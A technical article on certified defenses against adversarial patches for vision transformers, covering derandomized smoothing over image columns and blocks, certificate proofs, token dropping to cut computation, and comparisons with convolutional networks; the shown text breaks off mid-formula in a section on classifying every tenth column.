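# Token dropping and masking as defenses against adversarial patches on vision transformers

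## Patches, tokens and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to change a classifier's prediction. A physical patch can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses or a printed shirt. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a vector called a token. It can assign a label using only some of the tokens, so several defenses run it on many partly hidden copies of an image, chosen so that some copies hide the patch completely wherever it is. For many images, these defenses yield a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the label, or that none can do so without setting off an alarm. Other defenses search for traces of a patch inside the network but don't provide a certificate.

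### What the attacker controls

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch attack in 2017 with physical patches that work on many different images, according to *PatchGuard* (2020). Patches fitted to a single image do more damage. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that one such attack, LaVAN, cuts accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) to 0% with a square of 42 by 42 pixels, which covers 2% of a 299-by-299 image.

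*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives a threat model that also fits the later defenses. The attacker knows the network in full and places a patch at one of a set of allowed locations. They can set the pixels inside the patch to any legal values but can't change any pixels outside it. Unlike the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, a patch can be glaring, though a person will still name the object correctly.

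Defenders usually assume one square patch that covers 1, 2 or 3% of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, the patch is about 23, 32 or 39 pixels wide. A 32-pixel square fits into such an image at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and the attacker can fill it with any pixel values, so there are too many possible attacks to check one by one. A guarantee against the square also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

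### From image squares to a label

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applying a language model's architecture to images with as few changes as possible. They call the squares that make up each image "patches", but "image squares" is safer here because it avoids confusion with adversarial patches.

Take a color image of height H and width W, and squares of P by P pixels. The number of squares is N = HW/P², so a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel squares gives 196 of them, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix E maps these numbers to a vector of fixed length (768 in the "Base" model, 1,024 in the "Large" one), and the network then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the square's place in the grid. One extra vector, the class token, corresponds to no part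 of the image and goes in front. The input to the first layer is therefore

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x_N E] + E_pos

where E_pos holds the position vectors. Twelve layers follow in the Base model, each in two steps. Self-attention comes first: for every token it computes a weight for each token in the set, according to how well vectors derived from the two match, and uses the weights to average information from all of them. Then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. After the last layer a classifier reads the class token alone and outputs the label.

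Self-attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, so a patch in one corner can affect the class token and every other token within one layer. A defense that drops tokens to rule out the patch's influence has to drop them before the first layer mixes them.

The ViT design does not by itself protect against adversarial patches. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a small ViT and ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, with the same recipe and attacked individual image squares. Attacking one square, 0.5% of the image, fooled the ViT on 61.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50. With four squares, the rates rose to 100% and 87.2%. The attack draws the ViT's attention to the patch, and the convolutional network has no equivalent mechanism. In *Vision Transformers*,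 Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) found that techniques for making realistic patches against convolutional networks also work against ViTs, and that the scale and method of pre-training strongly affect how well a model resists them.

### Why tokens can be left out

The formula for z₀ works for any N. Self-attention can average over 14 tokens as easily as over 196, and the second step of each layer handles tokens one at a time. Each token contains the vector for its own position, whichever other tokens are present. Removing some tokens therefore leaves the rest unchanged, and the network receives a shorter but valid input.

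A convolutional network cannot drop part of an image, because its filters slide across a continuous grid of pixels. A region can only be hidden by filling it in, usually with black, and the filters then process the filled region and its edges like any other image content. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by removing 16-pixel squares from ImageNet pictures step by step, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for a small ViT. ResNet-50's predictions drifted toward classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, apparently because it treated the pattern of black squares as the object. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible. The ViT's predictions mostly stayed the same, and those that changed tended to move to a related class.

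Part of this gap comes from training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the models on images with half of the squares removed at random, ResNet-50 became much steadier, while the ViT behaved about as before. Defenders usually do train on partial images, so the untrained comparison somewhat overstates the transformer's advantage. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, training both kinds of network on images with everything hidden except one narrow column. The small ViT was still up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on such columns. They also ran their ViTs with the fully hidden tokens left in, and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that once a network has trained on partial images, dropping tokens mainly saves computation. The better accuracy seems to come from attention, which can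 concentrate on a small visible region without first building up a representation of it through many local filters.

### How the first defenses failed

The earliest patch defenses tried to find the patch and neutralize it before classification, but they had no proof of robustness. Digital Watermarking computes how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss and masks unusually dense clusters of influential pixels. Neighboring pixel values change abruptly inside a typical patch, so Local Gradient Smoothing dims pixels in proportion to that change.

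Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking both did well against an attacker who ignored them. Chiang and colleagues then tested them against an attacker who knew about the defense. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the smoothing step when computing the gradients that guide the attack. Digital Watermarking contains a step without usable gradients, so they ran that step normally in the forward pass and treated it as the identity function in the backward pass. The table shows the remaining accuracy on ImageNet.

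| Defense | Attacker | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, so the test was a lenient one.

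Such an attack is adaptive, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. Testing a defense against an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee that it is robust, either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses it examined, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. None of the thirteen was a patch defense. The closest compresses the image before classifying it, to defend against attacks that change a limited number of scattered pixels. Defeating it took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

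Testing a defense against real attacks gives only an upper bound on its true accuracy under attack, which counts an image only if the label stays correct for *every* allowed patch location and content. A real attack tries only some of these, so a better one may lower the measured accuracy. Chiang and colleagues introduced the first certified patch defense, which gives a lower bound. It lets every pixel in the patch take any possible value and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each of the network's internal values. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case at every location, no allowed patch can change the label. In one of their comparisons, on CIFAR-10 (32-pixel images in ten classes) with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, a model had 33.9% accuracy without an attack, 29.1% under the attack they tried and 24.9% certified accuracy. Its true accuracy under attack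 lies between the last two figures. The method severely reduced accuracy on unattacked images, and Chiang and colleagues doubted that it would scale to ImageNet. Even so, the failure of the earlier defenses prompted many more certified ones, according to *PatchCleanser* (2021).

### Recovery, detection and the limits of a proof

*CrossCert* (2024) formally defines the two kinds of certificate. For an image x, g(x) is the label the defended model gives, v(x) is the model's alarm, and A(x) is the set of all images that an allowed patch can make from x.

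- Certified recovery: g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x).
- Certified detection: for every x′ in A(x), if g(x′) ≠ g(x), then v(x′) = true.

Recovery is the stronger guarantee, because the system keeps working during the attack, but it is not always possible. *PatchCensor* (2021) points out that a patch may cover the part of the image that identifies the object, and then no method can recover the correct label. Detection is a weaker guarantee, and its certified accuracy tends to be higher. *PatchGuard*, a recovery defense, reports 57.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, and 62.1% for a detection-only defense. But when a detector raises an alarm, somebody else has to make the decision. The definition of detection also permits false alarms, both on clean images and on patched images whose label did not change, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the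 system may settle for triggering them.

Researchers still publish defenses without a proof. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) add a filter against corrupted regions to a vision transformer and report 46.3% accuracy under four simultaneous LaVAN patches of 1% each. Few certificates address four patches at once. But this accuracy was measured against LaVAN, so it is only an upper bound on accuracy against worst-case patches.

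Papers on certified defenses often report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds at a stated patch size. The correct label is a separate requirement because the formulas above don't involve the true label, so the proof can succeed on an image that the model mislabels. If the proof fails for an image, a working attack may or may not exist.

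A certificate holds for one image, one model and one stated set of patches. Certified accuracy depends on the size and shape of those patches. In results listed by Salman and colleagues, a version of *PatchGuard* tuned to patches of 2% of the image certifies 26.0% of ImageNet test images at that size and none at 3%. When Chiang and colleagues recomputed their certificates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for patches of 25 pixels, certified accuracy was 59.7% for a square and 32.4% for a line. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) objects to earlier certified defenses on the grounds that defenders rarely know what patch size to expect. Defenders also don't know whether an image is still clean, whereas published certified accuracies usually start from clean test images.

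### Keeping a little or hiding a little

On the grid of 14 by 14 tokens, a 32-pixel patch covers four tokens if its edges line up with the grid. If it is shifted by a few pixels in both directions, it touches a three-by-three block of tokens, so a defender has to allow for nine.

One way to keep those nine tokens out of most predictions is to classify the image 14 times, each time keeping a single column of the grid (14 tokens) and dropping the other 182, and then take a vote. The patch appears in three of these copies. The other eleven get the same labels they would have got without it, whatever the attacker painted. The network will often guess wrong because each copy shows only 7% of the picture, but the attacker controls at most three of the fourteen votes, so a large enough lead for one label proves that the patch could not have changed the result.

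The other way is to hide very little, dropping only a block of three by three tokens from each copy of the image. The remaining 187 tokens cover 95% of the image, which is usually enough for a correct label. The block has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions, and only one of them hides the whole patch. The other 143 copies contain at least part of it, and the defender does not know which copy is clean. A majority vote would let the attacker decide the label, so a defense of this type has to use the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the copies.

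## Voting over columns and blocks of the image

The vote over fourteen columns is a coarse version of derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. In their version, a column can start at any pixel, not only at the edge of a token. Each copy of the image that shows a single column is called an ablation, and the network that labels it is called the base classifier. The method guarantees certified recovery without requiring the defender to find the patch.

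### Why the visible pixels form a column

Derandomized smoothing developed from randomized smoothing, a family of defenses that classify many randomly altered copies of an input and return the most common label. Levine and Feizi had already built one against attackers who change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It keeps a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy and hides the rest. This defense also applies to patches, which are a special case of that attack, but it works badly against them because at least one of the scattered pixels is likely to fall on the patch.

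Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an image of 8 by 8 pixels and a patch of 3 by 3. If a copy keeps four random pixels, the chance that at least one belongs to the patch is 46%. If the four pixels form a 2-by-2 square, the chance is 25%. Adjacent pixels are also easier to classify than the same number of scattered ones. On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, voting over random pixels certified at most 13.3% of images, and none once a copy showed 50 pixels or more. Voting over columns 4 pixels wide certified 58.1%. The random-pixel certificate covers any 25 pixels, wherever they lie, but the extra coverage doesn't help against a patch.

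Using columns also lets the defender count every vote. In the older defense, the best setting for MNIST kept 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ different copies, so the defender had to sample tens of thousands of them and allow for sampling error. An image 32 pixels wide has only 32 columns, so the base classifier can label them all, which is why the defense is called "derandomized". On CIFAR-10, counting all the columns certified 57.4% of images, compared with 50.4% when columns were sampled at random.

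### From votes to a proof

For an image w pixels wide and ablations b pixels wide, the defense has four steps.

1. Make w ablations, one starting at each pixel column. An ablation that runs past the right edge continues from the left edge.
2. Run the base classifier on each ablation and take its label as one vote.
3. For each label c, count the votes. Call the total n_c(x), where x is the image.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

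Now suppose an attacker adds a patch m pixels wide, covering pixel columns i to i + m − 1. An ablation that starts at column j shows columns j to j + b − 1. It shows some of the patch only if it starts no later than the patch ends (j ≤ i + m − 1) and ends no earlier than the patch starts (j + b − 1 ≥ i). The starting column j must therefore lie between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1, which leaves

Δ = m + b − 1

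possible values. Wrapping around the edge changes which ablations these are but not how many.

Every other ablation is identical in the clean image x and the patched image x′, so its vote stays the same. In the worst case, all Δ affected ablations had voted for the winner c and now vote for a rival c′. The winner loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so

n_c(x′) − n_c′(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − n_c′(x) − 2Δ.

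If c's lead over every other label exceeds 2Δ, the right-hand side is positive for each of them and c still wins. The proof requires only that hidden pixels cannot affect the base classifier's output. It holds even if the base classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will rarely produce a large enough lead.

For an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, with ablations 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the lead must exceed 100 of the 224 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the narrowest certified result is 163 to 61. An attacker who flips 50 votes can reduce it to 113 to 111, but the same label still wins. At 162 to 62, the same attack produces a tie at 112. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the label with the lower number in the class list, so a lead of exactly 100 is sufficient when the winner has the lower number. Salman and colleagues use the simpler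 rule that the lead must exceed 100.

When votes are split among more than two labels, an image can be certified with fewer votes for the winner. If the winner gets 111 of the 224 votes and no other label gets more than 10, its lead is at least 101, so the image is certified even though the winner has less than half the vote. The usual bound in randomized smoothing would not certify this image, because it treats every other vote as going to a single rival and so requires at least 163 votes for the winner. Counting each label's votes exactly avoids that assumption, which helps on a dataset with 1,000 classes, where wrong votes tend to be spread across many labels.

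Levine and Feizi also let an ablation vote for every label whose score reaches a threshold, so it can vote for several labels or none. The threshold is 0.3 in their best CIFAR-10 and MNIST models. The proof still works, since one ablation can change any label's count by at most one. On MNIST, the threshold raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many columns of a handwritten digit are completely black, and a classifier that must output one label would label them arbitrarily. On CIFAR-10, where almost any column shows something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

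### Which patches the certificate covers

The patch width m affects only the lead required for certification, so the same votes can be used to check every width. An image with a lead of L votes is certified for all whole-number widths m < L/2 − b + 1. With 19-pixel ablations, a lead of 102 certifies widths up to 32 pixels, and a lead of 150 certifies widths up to 56. The defender doesn't have to choose a patch size in advance, whereas *PatchGuard* has to fix the size of its mask before it classifies anything.

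The lead in a vote cannot exceed the number of ablations, which is 224 for a 224-pixel image. Even a unanimous vote can therefore be certified only if 224 > 2(m + b − 1). With b = 19, the widest patch the rule can certify is 93 pixels, or 17% of the image if the patch is square. Wider ablations lower this limit, to 75 pixels at b = 37. A patch of 95 pixels or more touches over half of the 19-pixel ablations, so an attacker can control most of the votes and choose the label.

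The proof does not depend on the patch's height, so a certificate for a 32-pixel square also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image, a seventh of its area. It also covers any number of separate patches within those 32 columns of pixels. But a strip 128 pixels wide and 8 high has the same area as the square and touches 146 of the 224 ablations, so no vote can certify the image against it. Two 32-pixel patches separated horizontally can touch 100 ablations, in which case the lead would have to exceed 200.

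Classifying rows instead of columns reverses this, so that the flat strip is easy to defend against and the tall one impossible. But on MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified fewer images with rows (45.3%) than with columns (53.2%).

The certificate also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. When Levine and Feizi attacked their CIFAR-10 model with tiny changes to every pixel, which alter every ablation, it did somewhat worse than an undefended model.

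### Checking each patch position separately

The 2Δ rule assumes that every ablation the patch touches had voted for the winner. Often some of them hadn't, so the winner can lose fewer votes than the rule assumes. A more careful check goes through the patch positions one by one. For each position, it sets aside the votes of the ablations the patch would touch, counts the remaining votes for each class, and adds all the votes it set aside to each rival's count in turn. If the winner stays ahead of every rival at every position, the image is certified.

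*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which five ablations produce four votes for panda and one for cat, and a patch can touch two of them. Panda leads by 3, but the 2Δ rule requires a lead of more than 4. If the patch is on the right, where the cat vote is, panda keeps three votes and cat can reach only two, so the check succeeds. If the patch is on the left, it covers two panda votes, and cat can win by three to two. The image is not certified because the check must succeed at every position.

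The left-hand failure is typical. Wherever Δ neighboring ablations all vote for the winner, the careful check reduces exactly to the 2Δ rule. Such runs must be common, because neighboring 19-pixel ablations share 18 of their 19 pixel columns and usually get the same label. The gain from the careful check should therefore be small, and the measurements are mostly consistent with this. *PatchGuard*, which combines the check with a step that discards suspicious votes, reported 57.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 56.2% for plain derandomized smoothing. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023) reran both methods on the same kind of network in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* and got 57.2% and 57.1%.

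MajorCert takes three votes, over rows, columns and blocks, and returns the label that wins most of them. For each patch position, it lists every label that the patch could make each vote return. It certifies the image if the original label wins in every combination of these labels at every position. One vote can therefore be vulnerable at a given position as long as the other two are safe there. MajorCert certified 57.8% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-pixel patches and raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%, but it requires training and running three base classifiers. Most of the improvement was in clean accuracy, as one would expect from an ensemble.

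Position-by-position counting matters more when a system shows its k most likely labels and the defender only wants the true one to be among them. Suppose 17 ablations give panda 9 votes, dog 4 and cat 4, and a patch touches three panda ablations. That leaves 6, 4 and 4, with three votes under the attacker's control. Comparing panda with each rival separately gives all three votes to dog and then again to cat, so both could reach 7 and panda might come third. But the attacker would need four votes, two for dog and two for cat, for both to draw level with panda, so panda is certain to stay in the top two. With 1,000 classes, the separate comparisons count the same Δ votes up to 999 times. Zhou, Wang and colleagues count them once, and certify up to 57.3% of ImageNet images in this weaker sense against 96-pixel patches, where the pairwise method certifies none. Counting the votes once makes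 no difference when certifying the single top label, because one rival is enough to beat the winner.

### Blocks instead of columns

An ablation can also show a square block of b by b pixels. One block starts at each pixel in the image and wraps around the edges if needed. An m-by-m patch touches the blocks that start within a range of m + b − 1 rows and m + b − 1 columns, so Δ = (m + b − 1)². The rest of the proof is unchanged.

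The important quantity is Δ as a share of all the votes, although the square alone makes small blocks look good and large ones look bad. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and blocks of 75 pixels, Δ is 106² = 11,236 out of 50,176, and the required lead is 45% of the votes, the same as for 19-pixel columns. The block shows 11% of the pixels and the column 8.5%, so on these numbers blocks seem the better choice.

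Voting over blocks does worse than voting over columns. Salman and colleagues tried block sizes from 55 to 115 pixels and, with their largest vision transformer, certified up to 5 percentage points fewer ImageNet images than with columns. They used only a subset of the blocks in this search to reduce computation, but they still certified fewer images than with columns when they used all 50,176 blocks at size 75.

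Levine and Feizi's best settings for CIFAR-10 can be compared more closely, because columns 4 pixels wide and blocks 12 pixels wide both let a 5-pixel patch affect exactly a quarter of the votes. At the same voting threshold, blocks had higher clean accuracy (86.7% against 84.0%) but lower certified accuracy (55.7% against 58.1%). Voting over blocks chose the correct class more often, but less often by a large enough margin for certification. Certification requires consistent answers from nearly all parts of the image, and blocks seem to vary more in how much they reveal, since a column always includes the middle rows, where photographers tend to put the subject, while a block may show only sky.

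Wrapping probably makes this worse. Only 18 of the 224 columns (each 19 pixels wide) run over the edge of the image, but 55% of the 75-pixel blocks do, and each of those appears as two or four separate pieces along opposite edges. Leaving out the wrapped blocks wouldn't work, because only 150 × 150 = 22,500 blocks would remain, a patch near the center would touch 11,236 of them, and one dissenting vote in a thousand would be enough to prevent certification. Neither paper tests this explanation, and there is some evidence against part of it. On MNIST, ablations made of two separate 4-pixel blocks certified 43.4% of images, nearly as many as the best single block (44.0%), so splitting a block may do less harm than placing it at the edge.

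One advantage of blocks over columns is that they treat width and height alike. The strip of 128 by 8 pixels that columns cannot handle touches 82 × 202 = 16,564 of the 75-pixel blocks, or 33%. A lead of more than 66% of the votes would certify an image against the strip in either orientation. Published comparisons use square patches, so they do not show this advantage.

### Transformers as the base classifier

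With a convolutional network as base classifier, derandomized smoothing had low accuracy on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a 42-pixel patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. Under their proof, the only way to improve these results at a fixed ablation width is to label the ablations better. Salman and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer that drops the fully hidden tokens, and kept the vote and the certificate unchanged.

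The experiment compared three transformers with three convolutional networks of similar or larger size: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wide residual network, WRN-101-2. All six were pretrained on full ImageNet images and then fine-tuned on columns 19 pixels wide. The table gives the results in percent, with certified accuracy for square patches covering 1, 2 and 3% of the image.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
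|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5M | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 12M | 69.8 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| ViT-Small | 22M | 79.7 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 76.1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-Base | 86M | 81.7 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| WRN-101-2 | 126M | 78.9 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 |

At every size, the transformer certifies more images than its convolutional counterpart. ViT-Small even beats WRN-101-2, which has almost six times as many parameters. The best earlier results at 2% were 26.0% for *PatchGuard* and 22.9% for BagCert. Salman and colleagues added BagCert, another voting defense, to the published version of their comparison.

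The 13-point gap between ViT-Small and ResNet-50, usually cited as the benefit of transformers, overstates that benefit. ResNet-50 seems poorly suited to training on 19-pixel columns, since it certifies fewer images in the table than ResNet-18 despite being larger and more accurate on full images. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues trained and tested ViT-Small and ResNet-50 on column widths from 1 to 67 pixels. ResNet-50 certified about 27% of images at 37 pixels, while ViT-Small improved on its 19-pixel result by only 1.3 points at its best width. With each network at its best width, the gap is about 6 points.

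Some of the remaining gap may not come from the architecture either. The transformers started from checkpoints produced with a newer training recipe than the ResNets', and ViT-Small was already 3.6 points more accurate on full images. Yet its lead in clean accuracy grew to 12 points when both networks had to vote from 19-pixel columns, so the transformer seems to lose less when most of the image is gone. The convolutional networks also overfitted badly to the ablations. Salman and colleagues had to stop training these networks early to get the figures in the table, which lifted ResNet-50 well above the result Levine and Feizi published.

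On CIFAR-10 the differences are smaller. Against the larger of two patch sizes, ViT-Small had certified accuracy of 63.8% and clean accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 59.0% and 86.4% for ResNet-50 and 67.6% and 90.8% for ViT-Base. Salman and colleagues label this patch size 4 by 4 pixels, but they compare their results with figures for *PatchGuard* and the original derandomized smoothing that Zhou and colleagues list under 5 by 5 pixels in their 2023 tables. The comparison among the new models is sound, but their margin over the older defenses may partly reflect a smaller patch.

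The loss of clean accuracy is still substantial. With 19-pixel columns, ViT-Base falls 12.4 points, from 81.7% to 69.3%, and ResNet-50 falls 24.7 points. Only 55% of the images that the defended ViT-Base labels correctly are certified against a 2% patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which hides small regions instead, still gives the loss of clean accuracy as its main objection to voting defenses.

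### How wide the columns should be

Wider columns give the base classifier more of the image, so it makes fewer mistakes, which raises clean accuracy and the winning class's lead. But the patch also touches more ablations, so the required lead grows by two votes for each extra pixel of width. The next table gives results from Levine and Feizi for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5-pixel patch, and from Salman and colleagues for ViT-Base on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch.

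| Dataset | Column width | Required lead (2Δ as a share of the ablations) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 32 pixels | 31% | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50% | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 63% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75% | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 94% | 92.3% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet | 19 of 224 pixels | 45% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet | 25 | 50% | 71.1% | 38.8% |
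| ImageNet | 37 | 61% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy peaks with columns 4 pixels wide and then falls, steeply at the largest widths. At 11 pixels the vote has to be almost unanimous, yet 45% of the images still pass. On ImageNet, widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels adds 3.9 points of clean accuracy and does not change certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues got this improvement without retraining, by using the wider columns on a model trained with 19-pixel ones. The clean accuracy of the defended ViT-Base is then 3 points below that of an undefended ResNet-50. The same transformer without the defense seems a fairer baseline, and the loss against it is 8.5 points.

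Salman and colleagues treat the two datasets as behaving differently, and found the same drop on CIFAR-10 with their own models. Part of the difference comes from scale. A 37-pixel column covers 17% of an ImageNet image, equivalent to a column of 5 to 6 pixels on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at those widths is only about 2 points below its peak. Accuracy falls steeply only when columns cover a quarter of the image or more. ImageNet still looks flatter over the comparable range, perhaps because a narrow column leaves more doubt among 1,000 classes than among ten, so each extra pixel of width adds more correct votes to offset those it exposes to the patch.

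Levine and Feizi found that the best column width on CIFAR-10 hardly changed with the size of the patch, for patches up to 9 pixels. A defender can therefore train one base classifier, choose the column width for clean accuracy, and then work out how large a patch each image can withstand. The defense runs the classifier 224 times for every image, which made it about two hundred times slower than an ordinary prediction when the base classifier was ResNet-50.

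## Cutting the cost by dropping tokens and skipping positions

The defense makes 224 predictions for each ImageNet image, and most of the computation is on pixels the defender has hidden. A vision transformer can avoid this computation by dropping the hidden tokens. Salman and colleagues made the vote almost seven times faster this way, then another ten times faster by classifying only every tenth column. Dropping tokens doesn't change the certificate, but skipping columns changes Δ, the number of votes a patch can affect, and the published formula for the new Δ is wrong.

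### How the tokens are dropped

For each ablation, the procedure starts with an image whose hidden pixels are set to 0 and a same-sized mask that is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones.

1. Divide the image and the mask into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Discard every square whose part of the mask contains only zeros.
3. Turn each remaining square into a token, adding the position vector for its place in the full 14-by-14 grid.
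4. Run the class token and these tokens through the attention layers and read off a label.

The defense classifies every ablation and counts the labels. Each token's position vector must match its place in the full grid, so a token from the ninth column of squares keeps that column's vector even when it comes first in the shortened list. For a given column position, every image keeps the same squares, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process a large batch of images at once.

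The certificate holds whether or not tokens from fully hidden squares are dropped. A fully hidden square contains only zeros, whatever the attacker painted there, so its token is the same for every image. Keeping these tokens would slow the computation but give the attacker no influence.

### Squares that are only partly hidden

If a square is partly hidden, its hidden pixels must be set to 0 before it becomes a token, because the embedding matrix E mixes all 768 numbers in the square into every entry of the token, and no later step can remove the hidden pixels. For example, a visible 19-pixel column that starts at the left edge of the image covers the first column of squares and three pixels of the second column's width. The procedure keeps both columns of squares, so the other 13 pixels of width in the second must be set to 0.

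Embedding the original image once and then picking out the tokens that each column touches saves 223 embedding steps but invalidates the proof. The column at the left edge would reveal 32 pixels of width instead of 19. A patch starting at pixel 20 lies outside the 19-pixel column but inside the second column of squares, so it could change a vote that the proof treats as safe. In the worst case, a 32-pixel patch touches three columns of squares, which together are 48 pixels wide, and can affect 48 + 19 − 1 = 66 votes instead of 50. An attacker could then overturn a lead of 130, which the program would still certify because it accepts any lead above 100. The shortcut is valid only if the defender raises the required lead to more than 132.

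The value that replaces the hidden pixels matters less. Levine and Feizi added color channels so that a hidden pixel would differ from every real color. Salman and colleagues used 0 and reproduced the earlier results. Both choices are safe because the attacker cannot influence the replacement value.

### How much time this saves

The number of remaining tokens depends on where the column starts. A 19-pixel column touches two columns of squares (28 tokens) from 14 of every 16 starting pixels, and three (42 tokens) from the other two. The average is just under 30 of the 196 tokens, or 15%.

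In a transformer layer with N tokens, each a vector of length d, the computation for attention grows as N²d because every token is compared with every other. The computation for the fully connected operations, which process each token separately, grows as Nd². Salman and colleagues estimate that keeping only a column of width b from an image of h by w pixels, divided into squares of p by p, reduces N from hw/p² to hb/p². This reduces the computation for attention by a factor of (w/b)² and for the fully connected operations by a factor of w/b, which is about 12 for a 19-pixel column. The estimate is optimistic for narrow columns because it ignores partly hidden squares. When those are included, a 19-pixel column reduces the number of tokens by a factor of 6.6.

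The quadratic reduction in attention computation hardly matters at this size. A standard layer needs about 2N²d multiplications to compare and average N tokens of dimension d, and about 12Nd² for everything else. In ViT-Base, with 196 tokens plus the class token and d = 768, the attention term adds only 4% to the rest. Total computation is therefore nearly proportional to the number of tokens, and going from 197 to 29 should reduce the computation per pass by a factor of about seven.

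The measurements agree well with this. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, an undefended ViT-Base took 0.95 seconds to classify 1,024 images. At that speed, 224 full passes would take about 213 seconds. With dropping, the vote took 31.5 seconds, which is 6.8 times faster.

Some of the other timings may be less exact than they appear. ViT-Base has the same time for 25-pixel columns as for 19-pixel ones, although a 25-pixel column touches three columns of squares from half of its starting positions. ViT-Small takes 14.0 seconds at 19 pixels and 20.6 seconds at both 25 and 37. This suggests that Salman and colleagues timed one column position per setting and multiplied by 224. The resulting error should be only about 6% for 19-pixel columns, but the ViT-Base time for 25-pixel columns may be a fifth too low.

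A ResNet can't drop the hidden pixels, so it gets no such saving. ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds for an ordinary pass over the 1,024 images and 149.5 seconds for the vote, at every column width. ViT-Small, with a similar number of parameters, votes almost 11 times faster. ViT-Base is 22 times faster than the wide residual network WRN-101-2, and also faster than ResNet-18 (39.8 seconds), which has a seventh as many parameters. The speedup let Salman and colleagues compare column widths on ImageNet, which Levine and Feizi had done only on CIFAR-10.

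Computation is a smaller problem on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 32 columns. Salman and colleagues enlarge these images to 224 pixels before classifying them, so a 4-pixel column becomes 28 pixels wide and touches about 38 tokens on average. The whole vote then processes about six times as many tokens as an ordinary prediction. On ImageNet, the vote still takes 33 times as long as an undefended ViT-Base. Any further large speedup has to come from classifying fewer columns.

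### Classifying every tenth column

Neighboring columns overlap almost completely, so many of the 224 votes are redundant. With a stride of s, the defense classifies only columns that start s pixels apart, so a stride of 10 leaves about 22 votes.

The proof works as before with a new value of Δ. A patch m pixels wide can change an ablation only if the ablation starts within a particular run of m + b − 1 neighboring pixels. If the starting points are evenly spaced, s pixels apart, such a run contains at most

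Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉
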